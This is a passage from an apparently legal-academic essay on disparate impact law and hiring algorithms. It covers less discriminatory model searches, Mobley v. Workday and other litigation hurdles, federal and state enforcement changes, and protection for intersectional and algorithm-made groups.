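| Correct decisions about B | 780 | 780 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Both models pass 500 people, of whom 350 would do the job well, and both make 1,600 correct decisions out of 2,000. The second model rejects 30 members of A whom the first passed, and passes 30 more members of B. The inputs barely help predict whether these 60 people would succeed, and half of each set of 30 would. Passing such a person is as likely to be a mistake as rejecting them, so a company can change many of these decisions without losing accuracy.

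Developers can get different models without meaning to. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, and these choices determine many borderline decisions. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one of the resulting models to another.

The second model would satisfy the four-fifths rule, though its four-point gap is still about 2.1 standard errors, just enough for a prima facie case under the usual significance test. The claimant could also now name 30 members of B who would have passed under this model, which she could not do before, but a third model, just as accurate, might pass a different 30. Because the names depend on which alternative her expert happens to find, they are weak evidence of who was harmed. The existence of the second model is still good evidence that the company could have avoided some of the disparity.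 Whether the company may choose that model because it passes more members of B is a separate question of disparate treatment.

### The proposed duty to search

A company typically defends a disparity by saying that it needs an accurate model and that accuracy requires the disparity, as Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues explain in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025). The second claim is false if equally accurate models with smaller disparities exist. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and Mingwei Hsu argued from model multiplicity that a company should have to make a reasonable search for such models itself, instead of waiting for a claimant to produce one.

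This would require the employer to address alternatives at the second step of the test, instead of leaving them to the claimant at the third. The practical case for this is strong, because the employer has the training data, code and staff to compare models before it rejects anyone. A claimant would have to build a rival model years later, using whatever data a court made the employer hand over.

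Title VII's wording is an obstacle to the proposal because the claimant must demonstrate an alternative that the employer "refuses" to adopt, and a company that never looked for one has not obviously refused anything. The proposal therefore relies on the second step, where the employer must prove business necessity. Under the proposal, the employer cannot prove this without looking for alternatives. That is a reasonable reading, but it shifts to the employer most of the work that Congress assigned to the claimant.

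Dai and colleagues support the proposal with a theoretical result. For a fixed group of people, they studied all possible patterns of decisions with accuracy within a chosen margin of the best achievable. A pattern picked at random was much less fair than the fairest one, so a company that ignores fairness is unlikely to find a good alternative by luck. However, some of these patterns are ones that no ordinary training method would produce, so the result is an upper limit on what a search could achieve, and a company should expect less.

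### Gains that disappear on new data

A search for a less exclusionary model can appear to find one by chance. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have a true gap of ten percentage points between groups A and B, and measures each on 1,000 people from each group. Chance moves each measured gap by about 1.9 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 100 models would appear to have a gap of only about five points, but its gap in use would still be ten. In practice, developers usually test all the models on the same people, so the errors are partly correlated and the apparent improvement is smaller.

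Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the reduction in disparity remains when a selected model is applied to new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They then drew up to 100 versions at a time, selected the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. They repeated this 2,000 times.

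On census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the search modestly reduced the gap. Compared with the average of the versions drawn, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful as predictors, while logistic regression became slightly less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. The version it selected had the smallest gap on new data in only about 1% of runs, no better than picking one of the 100 versions at random.

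Even on the census data, the search picked the version that proved best in only 30% to 73% of runs. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often have considered and rejected a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against some scholars' suggestion that companies be punished for this. The warning seems right, because punishment would leave a company that searched worse off than one that had never looked.

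Claimants can also be misled, or mislead a court, because an expert with enough freedom can almost always construct a model that beats the company's on existing data. In an extreme case, a rule could pass only the people who succeeded in one dataset and everyone in a second. It would be perfectly accurate on the first and have no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for hiring. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected, in future use, to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to be wary of a claimant who offered a complicated neural network in place of a simple model.

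Their definition does not specify which data to use. Suppose two models looked identical before the company chose one, and the other later proved to have a smaller gap among actual applicants. Using the later data to decide whether the company did wrong seems unfair, but it would be foolish to ignore them when deciding which model it should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. A court could find no past violation and still expect the company to change models once someone shows it the new evidence. That would fit the statute's reference to an employer that refuses an alternative.

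### How far a company has to look

Laufer and colleagues show that accuracy and equal selection rates necessarily conflict only for very accurate models. Suppose 30% of 1,000 applicants from A and 20% of 1,000 from B would be good workers. Equalising the selection rates means changing at least 100 of a perfect model's decisions, for example by rejecting 50 good workers from A and passing 50 unsuitable applicants from B. The model would then be right 95% of the time. So for any model that is less than 95% accurate, some pattern of decisions is at least as accurate and has no disparity. An employer whose model is 80% accurate cannot argue that removing the disparity would necessarily reduce accuracy. But this does not give the claimant a usable model, because finding that pattern might require knowing in advance who will succeed.

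The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model gives a company little excuse not to search if the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better than the company's model, rather than the best possible. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly in every case. But they also prove that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the minimum level of discrimination.

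Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when to stop. A developer keeps retraining with the same random procedure and records the smallest gap found so far, u. After t models (with t greater than 1), the expected improvement from training one more is at most

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))],

where δ is the risk of error that the developer accepts. The part in square brackets limits the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. The other part, u, is the most that it could improve, since no gap can fall below zero. If the smallest gap is ten points and δ is 5%, one more model would reduce it by at most 1.1 points on average after 60 models, and by at most 0.2 points after 500. The developer stops when the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of training, and can show a court the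 calculation.

The limit is conservative. In experiments with public data on income, employment and mortgages, actual gains fell to hundredths of a percent per extra model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Training about four million models cost roughly $165 in computing.

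Given these figures, a company with a small model would struggle to argue that the search is too expensive. For a large lender, though, the figures probably understate the cost and overstate the benefit. Each experiment used a sample of 3,000 people, whereas lenders may have millions of records and thousands of inputs. Training on more data costs more, and the resulting models tend to differ less from one another. The stopping rule also covers only repetitions of one procedure, so a developer could prove that further retraining is pointless while still using a badly chosen target.

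### What "equally effective" means

The second model in the example is exactly as accurate as the first, but real alternatives are usually a little better or worse. Neither courts nor regulators have settled how much worse is acceptable. Hays and colleagues contrast two positions the Department of Housing and Urban Development has taken. In 2020 it stressed that companies need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

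*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a comparison of discrimination law with consumer protection law, lists three thresholds that financial institutions use for accepting an alternative model. Some accept one that performs within one or two percentage points of the original. Others accept one whose performance falls within the original's confidence interval, the range of values consistent with its test results. Others accept one that outperforms the institution's previous model.

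These thresholds can lead to very different results. If a company tests an 80% accurate model on 2,000 people, the confidence interval extends about 1.75 points either way, so the first two thresholds are nearly the same. With 200,000 people it extends less than 0.2 points, and an alternative that is one point less accurate would meet the first threshold and fail the second. The width of the interval shows how precisely the company has measured its model's accuracy, which has little to do with how much accuracy its business needs.

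Whether a model counts as a less exclusionary alternative also depends on whose accuracy is measured. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test of whether an alternative exists, given limited data. To qualify, an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately and at least as fair, and strictly better in some respect. The second model in the example qualifies. Now suppose that, of the 30 people exchanged in each group, 21 would do the job well instead of 15. Total accuracy would stay the same, but accuracy for A would fall from 82% to 80.8%, so the model would no longer qualify. Laufer and colleagues would still count it, because they measure overall accuracy. The test also starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists, so the company tends to win when data are scarce.

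A larger tolerance gives the company many more models to choose from, but Dai and colleagues find that the average model then loses about as much accuracy as the company allows. Suppose a company may change up to five of 100 decisions, and each change reduces accuracy by the same small amount. There are about 75 million ways to change exactly five decisions and only about four million ways to change fewer, so roughly 95% of the options change five. A company that accepts a loss of up to two points of accuracy should therefore expect to lose about two, unless its developers also look for more accurate models.

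### Who searches now

Lenders have the most experience with such searches, and their methods vary enormously. Most of those who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input, retraining the model and checking whether the disparity shrinks. This works poorly when inputs overlap. In the model based on address and schooling, dropping schooling reduces the difference between the groups' average scores only from 5.3 points to 3.6, because address contains much of the same information. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, dropping any one may have almost no effect. A few firms instead train thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

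Executives usually decide whether to adopt a less exclusionary model found in the search, and some allow no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee asked why firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, but won't accept a smaller decline to reduce a disparity. A claimant's lawyer could usefully ask an employer the same question, to test its claim of necessity against its own conduct.

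Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models because they fear disparate treatment claims. One engineer said modellers learned only that they had to change a model and did not see the analysis from which they could have learned how. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, since someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. Such a limit conflicts with the repeated retraining that Hays and colleagues recommend.

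The interviews did not include smaller lenders, and interviewees may have overstated their firms' efforts. But several said their firms searched for less exclusionary models because government examiners expected it. One lawyer worried more about an unpleasant examination than a lawsuit, and said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact liability from its main lending regulation, and employers never faced such routine examinations.

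## Who can bring the claim, and who enforces the law when nobody does

An employer has to justify its classifier only if someone brings a case. Suppose one of the 800 rejected members of group B gets an email saying the company has chosen other candidates. Title VII does not require the company to tell her that a model screened her, let alone how the model treated the other 1,999 applicants.

Derek Mobley had more evidence. He is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from one vendor, Workday, and all of them turned him down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations, including that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Someone who applies for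 three or four jobs will rarely see such a pattern.

### Deadlines, injury and arbitration

Title VII gives the applicant from B 180 days from her rejection to file a charge, a formal complaint, with the EEOC, or 300 days in states with their own anti-discrimination agency. She can sue only once the EEOC has closed the charge or given her permission. Mobley filed his charge in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, and sued in February 2023.

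These deadlines can pass before statistical proof is available. The small employer described earlier, with 20 applicants from each group a year, would need more than seven years of results before its gap became statistically significant. Someone it rejected in the first year would have to file long before then. Lewis v. City of Chicago (2010) partly eases this problem. Chicago had set a pass mark for a firefighters' exam and then hired from the results for years. Black applicants who fell below the mark filed charges more than a year after the city announced it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that they could challenge the later rounds of hiring, because each round was a new use of the practice. An employer that keeps using the same classifier can therefore face new claims, but a person who applied once still has only one deadline.

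She also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false flags, because an error that stayed in the bureau's files had not harmed anyone. An applicant rejected because of a classifier's score has a stronger claim to standing, since she lost a chance at a job. But if no recruiter saw her low score, her position is closer to that of the 6,332 people whose reports were not sent to businesses.

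How much injury she has to show depends on the remedy she asks for. In a later ruling in Mobley's case, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that applicants who want a court to stop a practice need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms and that they intend to apply again. They do not have to show that they were qualified or would have been hired. Under that test, all 800 rejected members of B could ask a court to stop the company from using the classifier. Damages may require more. If so, the applicant's one-in-eight chance of having lost anything is a problem again.

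An agreement she has already signed may keep her out of court. In Circuit City v. Adams (2001), a man had agreed on his job application form to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law covered the agreement. In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Court allowed employers to insist that workers arbitrate one at a time. If the company in the screening example used a form that required this, each of the 800 would need her own arbitration and her own statistical expert. Their average loss is $1,000 if each lost job means $8,000 in lost wages, as assumed earlier, so none of them would have a financial reason to start. She may be able to avoid arbitration by suing the vendor if she never signed anything with it, though some courts let a company rely on an arbitration clause in a contract it isn't party to.

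### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Claims this small are worth bringing only if many are combined. In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and they must show, among other things, that the whole class shares a common question.

Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011) involved roughly 1.5 million women who were current or former employees of the company. Women held some 70% of its hourly jobs but only a third of its management jobs. Wal-Mart left most decisions about pay and promotion to local managers, and the claimants argued that a company culture of stereotyping had influenced all of those decisions. Their expert, a sociologist, could not say whether stereotypes had affected 0.5% or 95% of them.

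Five justices held that the women's claims raised no common question, because the only policy that applied to all of them was to let managers decide. Thousands of managers had made the decisions, each possibly for different reasons, so proof that one woman had lost a promotion because of her sex would not show whether another had.

A shared model could supply the common question that those claimants lacked. The majority in Dukes repeated an earlier statement that applicants could sue as a class if an employer had "used a biased testing procedure". If one model with one threshold scored all 2,000 applicants in the screening example, whether it has a disparate impact has the same answer for every member of B.

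Recovering money for the whole group is harder. The lower courts in Dukes had planned to try a sample of the women's claims, then apply the success rate and average award to everyone else. All nine justices rejected this "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend each claim individually. Some appeals courts had earlier let judges divide a total among a whole class when nobody could reconstruct the individual hiring decisions, which is how the 800 would each get $1,000. Dukes makes that method easier to challenge. The members of B could therefore share a common question about the classifier and still lack a reliable way to collect back pay.

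### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued the vendor but no employer. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him file an amended one. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that she found one man's experience did not show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools he was challenging.

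In July 2024 Judge Lin allowed the amended disparate impact claims to proceed. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability statutes do the same. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. Judge Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in choosing whom to hire, so it is not the employer's agent. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Without agent liability, she wrote, apparently nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination.

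The judge dismissed the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because it screens candidates but does not find them. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but knowledge of a disparity does not establish intent.

Mobley had no selection rates, so Judge Lin inferred a disparity from his own record, which she compared to 100 qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. That was enough to let a complaint go forward, but it is weak evidence of disparate impact. If a typical application has a 2% chance of getting past the first stage, and the chances are independent, 13% of people who apply 100 times will fail every time. If the chance is 10%, only about one in 38,000 will. Even if luck cannot explain his record, it shows only that something common to his applications counted against him, which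 could be his race or age, or some feature of his résumé unrelated to either. The pymetrics records contained more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, and a shared protected characteristic is not needed to explain the excess.

The agency theory is also open to challenge because an agent normally acts under the principal's control, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or direct it from moment to moment. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) replies that employers keep the right to control the model because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract, and that the law has long treated people who exercise their own professional judgement as agents. This is persuasive, but Workday can still argue that its software resembles the spreadsheet when customers configure it heavily, and an independent contractor when they configure it little.

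In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Unlike a class action, a collective includes only people who choose to join, and they must be "similarly situated". This one covers people aged forty and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 24, 2020, if the AI did not recommend them and its result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Workday objected that its customers choose which features to use and that effects would vary between them. Judge Lin replied that a "unified policy" can be proved by its overall effect, even if the disparity is larger in some units than in others, or absent from some. Workday also said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. She did not consider the scale of the alleged discrimination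 a reason to withhold notice from them.

Certification at this stage required little more than plausible allegations, and its only immediate effect was that people would receive notice of the case. In July 2025, Judge Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

One of two disputes in 2026 over which laws apply was whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Illinois and Florida, have held that they cannot, because the relevant clause mentions employees but not applicants, while the matching clause of Title VII mentions both. On March 6, Judge Lin held that they can, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday had argued that this reading depended on deference to the EEOC, which the Supreme Court ended in Loper Bright v. Raimondo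 (2024). Lin replied that the earlier ruling she was following had not relied on deference, and that a court may still find an agency's view persuasive.

The same day, she dismissed the claims under California law because the complaint did not connect the rejections to California. The claimants then added that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, and on June 22 she let those claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, point out that a vendor operating from California may now face claims under the state's law from applicants who live and apply elsewhere. In early July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the question of age claims immediately. An appeals court could still reverse her at the end of the case, after years of work on both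 sides.

In September the claimants also asked her to certify classes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340. The proposed classes allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed them on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday is trying to make this a case like Dukes again, with arguments summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective.

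One of Workday's arguments is that the AI may not have caused the claimants' rejections. The claimants who gave declarations had applied to 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and they reported rejection or silence from both groups. But most applicants are rejected or ignored wherever they apply, so a handful of declarations would look much the same even if a feature cut someone's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. The declarations also include no younger applicants for comparison. Selection rates by age, at employers with and without the features, would test causation far better.

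Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She may also have to decide whether the claimants' lawyers are fit to represent a class; she said in January that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". As of December 2026, no court has decided whether any Workday tool has a disparate impact, whether Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent, or whether the tools are job-related. No appeals court has ruled on the agency theory as applied to hiring software.

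### Is the obstacle information or law?

Kim and Eisler attribute the lack of successful cases to missing information, which would explain why Mobley is so unusual. They acknowledge legal difficulties, including standing, trade secrets and doubt about vendors' liability, but consider them secondary because most algorithmic discrimination never comes to light. The cases that reach court are the ones that happened to be conspicuous, and they think scholars have mistaken a shortage of information for a defect in the law.

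The outcome of Mobley's request for data supports them. He identified the vendor, survived two motions to dismiss and won permission to proceed as a collective, but his side still could not measure the disparity by age. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to order Workday to produce the results of its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday had not waived the privilege by advertising that it does such tests. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' records of applicants. Workday's contracts let it release them under a court order, but she held that this did not give it legal control of them. Some customers had told the claimants to get the records from Workday. By November, Workday could argue that the claimants' expert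 had not analysed age because the data he had obtained did not include it.

Legal rules on privilege and the definition of control produced much of that shortage, though, and a judge or legislature could change them. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing. A company that does this can learn of a disparity and use privilege to keep the figures from anyone who might sue over it.

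Applicants with perfect information would still face other obstacles. A fifty-five-year-old applicant who sues in Chicago with complete selection rates would lose an age disparate impact claim under current Seventh Circuit law. An applicant who has signed an arbitration agreement could have the same evidence and still have to proceed alone, for an average of $1,000. Kim and Eisler are probably right about why so few people begin a case, but for those who do, the legal hurdles seem more than secondary. The hurdles also reinforce each other, because a claimant often needs a large group to pay for the evidence required to keep that group together.

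A collective action also reaches few of the people concerned. Even if only a hundred million people had been eligible, the 15,000 who have joined would be about one in 6,700. A certified class would normally include everyone who did not opt out, so the March hearing matters much more than the number who have joined.

### Public enforcement and the federal withdrawal

A government agency can avoid most of these problems. An EEOC commissioner can file a charge without waiting for a complaint. In General Telephone v. EEOC (1980), the Supreme Court held that the agency can seek relief for a group without meeting the requirements for a class action. In EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), the Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement does not bind the agency.

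Public enforcement matters most where victims cannot notice the harm. In 2022 the Justice Department settled with Meta over the system that decided which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. People who were never shown an advertisement were unlikely to know they had a reason to complain. The settlement included a civil penalty of $115,054, and Kim and Eisler note that the Department called the case its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

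The EEOC never made much use of its advantages against classifiers. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that the agency had brought no suit of its own over an employer's use of artificial intelligence, even before the 2025 policy change. Its suit against iTutorGroup is consistent with this if a programmed age cut-off counts as ordinary software rather than AI. The agency did file a brief supporting Mobley.

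The EEOC then withdrew from disparate impact enforcement in stages. In January 2025 it took down its guidance on how disparate impact law applies to hiring algorithms. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The order also directed the EEOC to review its pending investigations. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact.

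One of those investigations looked into allegations by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that delivery quotas left drivers no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. When the EEOC closed her case, she sued the agency. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, because people ordinarily cannot sue to make the government investigate someone else. He suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

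An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people in Cross's position can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, but without the agency's investigators or its power to demand records. For someone who suspects a classifier of discriminating and has only a rejection email as evidence, those powers were the most valuable part of the process.

People cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI forbids programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin, and agencies had issued rules extending this to unjustified disparate impact. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that private people cannot sue to enforce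 the agencies' broader rules, which left enforcement to the agencies.

On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI. The Department funds many police forces and courts, some of which use risk scores like COMPAS. After Sandoval, a defendant who believed such a score was unjustifiably harsh on Black people could not sue under those rules but could ask the Department to investigate. The repeal leaves the Department with no Title VI disparate impact rules of its own to enforce.

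Housing claims are more secure. In the Inclusive Communities case, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, so they do not depend on a regulation. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to remove its disparate impact rule and leave the details to the courts. Removing the rule would reopen questions such as how costly a less discriminatory alternative may be, but it would not abolish the claim.

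Credit claims are much weaker. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Lenders had accepted that it did largely because of the regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now changed. The Justice Department's lawyers also think the Act does not cover it. Someone refused a mortgage can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, which does not apply to car loans or student loans.

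### What states have done

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that one of its models had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, putting Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. This input resembles the schools in the two-clue model, since a borrower's assessment depends on who else attended the same college. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to her office.

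No borrower had to discover the model, prove that a different one would have approved the loan, or organize a class action. Campbell relied partly on the state's consumer protection law, so the federal retreat from disparate impact did not stop her. But the parties settled, so no court decided whether using a college's default rate is unlawful. Another lender that uses the rate could still argue that it predicts repayment.

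In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's discrimination statute, including rules that cover automated hiring tools. Such state protection depends on where an applicant lives or where a vendor operates, and on whether the state has the staff to investigate. It may also face a federal challenge, because Executive Order 14281 directs the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws or whether those laws are unconstitutional.

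## Groups the statutes do not name

Private suits and public enforcement both start from a characteristic that a statute lists. Race and sex are both listed, but when five Black women sued in DeGraffenreid v. General Motors (1976), a federal court in Missouri would not let them bring a combined race and sex claim as Black women.

General Motors had employed white women at its St. Louis plant for years but hardly any Black women before 1970. When it laid off its newest workers in a recession, the Black women lost their jobs and sued. The trial court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women, and suggested that they take their race claim to another case pending against the company. It warned that letting them combine the race and sex claims would multiply protected classes by "permutation and combination". An appeals court upheld the result in 1977 because Title VII protects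 genuine seniority systems, but said it did not entirely accept the trial court's reasoning.

Most American courts now allow discrimination claims based on a combination of traits. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can be liable for discriminating against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk (2020), another held that women over forty can sue under Title VII as older women, although the statute does not cover age. The court relied partly on the statute's protection of individuals.

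*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes a stricter approach at the EU's Court of Justice. David Parris's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or become civil partners before Parris turned 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after he had turned 60. The court ruled in 2016 that neither his age nor his sexual orientation, taken alone, had led to unlawful discrimination, and that the two did not combine into a new category.

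A court that looks at one trait at a time can miss a large disparity. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 applicants, with 250 in each combination of group and sex:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 250 | 35 of 250 | 125 of 500 |
| Group B | 35 of 250 | 90 of 250 | 125 of 500 |
| Total | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 250 of 1,000 |

Groups A and B both pass at 25%, and so do men and women, so the impact ratio for each trait is 1. But women in A and men in B pass at 14%, and everyone else at 36%, a ratio of 0.39. Real models can show a milder version of this. In the experiment with 361,000 invented résumés, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men below white men but Black women above white women. With equal numbers of men and women, the two effects would partly cancel, leaving an average gap between Black and white applicants of 0.07 points out of 100.

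### Forty subgroups

Even where a court accepts the combination, the claimant needs enough people like her to prove a disparity. Two sexes, five racial groups, two age bands (under 40 and 40 or over) and disability status make 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 subgroups. An employer with 1,000 applicants averages 25 per subgroup, and many will be much smaller because the groups differ in size.

If 9 of the 25 people in one subgroup pass, the gap between them and a second subgroup of 25 is statistically significant only when 3 or fewer of the second subgroup pass. If 4 pass, the claim fails the usual significance test even though the impact ratio is 0.44. Comparing the second subgroup with all 975 other applicants helps a little, but if a quarter of those applicants pass, the gap is still just short of significant when only 2 of the 25 pass.

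Bommasani and colleagues followed EEOC guidance and excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. Their comparison for Black applicants covered 772 of the 1,746 positions, before any division by sex, age or disability.

Testing 40 subgroups also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a fair process, and the tests are independent, at least one will flag one 87% of the time. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but then they miss more real disparities. In the pymetrics records, 136 positions showed a disparity against Black applicants without such a correction and about 82 with it. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to about 6.

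Rerunning the model on more people, or combining results from employers that use it the same way, would ease the shortage of data, but a claimant with only one employer's records cannot do either.

### Open and closed lists

The 40 subgroups combine traits that a legislature chose to protect, but models can also sort people by facts that no legislature considered. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, mention Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An online shop might charge users of one browser more after finding that they look less closely at prices.

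They also imagine an electricity company that finds a pattern in its unpaid bills. Among people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5% disappear owing an average of €1,000. The company asks everyone in this group for a €1,000 deposit and everyone else for €100. If most of the group has dark skin, its members may have a claim for indirect discrimination. If the group's ethnic make-up matches the country's, and it doesn't differ in any other protected characteristic, they have no such claim. The company loses an average of €50 per member, but the 95% who would have paid their bills must still put down €1,000.

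Whether these customers can complain depends on how the legislature wrote its list of protected grounds. A closed list protects only the grounds it names. The main American employment, housing and credit statutes have closed lists, and so does the EU's Employment Equality Directive, which covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that this directive does not prohibit discrimination because of obesity, unless the obesity amounts to a disability.

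An open list names no grounds. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, makes everyone equal before the law. A semi-closed list gives examples, as in the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race or religion, "or other status". In theory, an open list would let the tenant of apartment 4A ask a court to review her insurance premium. The Convention might not help her, because the European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in light of the examples and does not extend it to every distinction. She would also have to argue that the state had failed to protect her from the insurer.

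Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see advantages in closed lists. Companies know in advance what they may not do, and an elected legislature has decided which distinctions are unacceptable. Open lists leave that decision to judges, who can respond only to the cases people bring. Legislatures do update their lists. The Charter, adopted in 2000, names disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features, none of which appears in the Convention of 1950. But public debate over each of these lasted for years, while retraining a model can create a new category of shopper every time.

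### Wachter's theory of artificial immutability

Wachter wants discrimination law to cover what she calls algorithmic groups, which are groups that a model creates or uses. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others make no sense to a human, such as people who move a mouse in a certain way or whose photographs share certain pixels. She assumes that neither kind correlates with a protected characteristic, because people in a group that correlates with one could rely on existing law.

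She concedes that these groups look very different from those the law now protects. Scholars usually justify protecting a trait on the grounds that people can't change it or shouldn't have to, that it has nothing to do with merit, that people who have it have suffered lasting disadvantage, or that it matters socially. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and a company can give them lower scores without considering them inferior. A group of people with similar mouse movements may exist for only a few weeks, without its members knowing about it.

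Wachter argues that these groups suffer the same harm as protected ones. Discrimination law protects access to jobs, loans, housing and education partly so that people can plan their lives. Someone who wants to go to university can work for good grades, because universities have long used grades, say so openly, and have an obvious reason to care about them. Nobody can work towards being a different race. Wachter argues that a model's criteria can be just as far beyond a person's control, which she calls artificial immutability.

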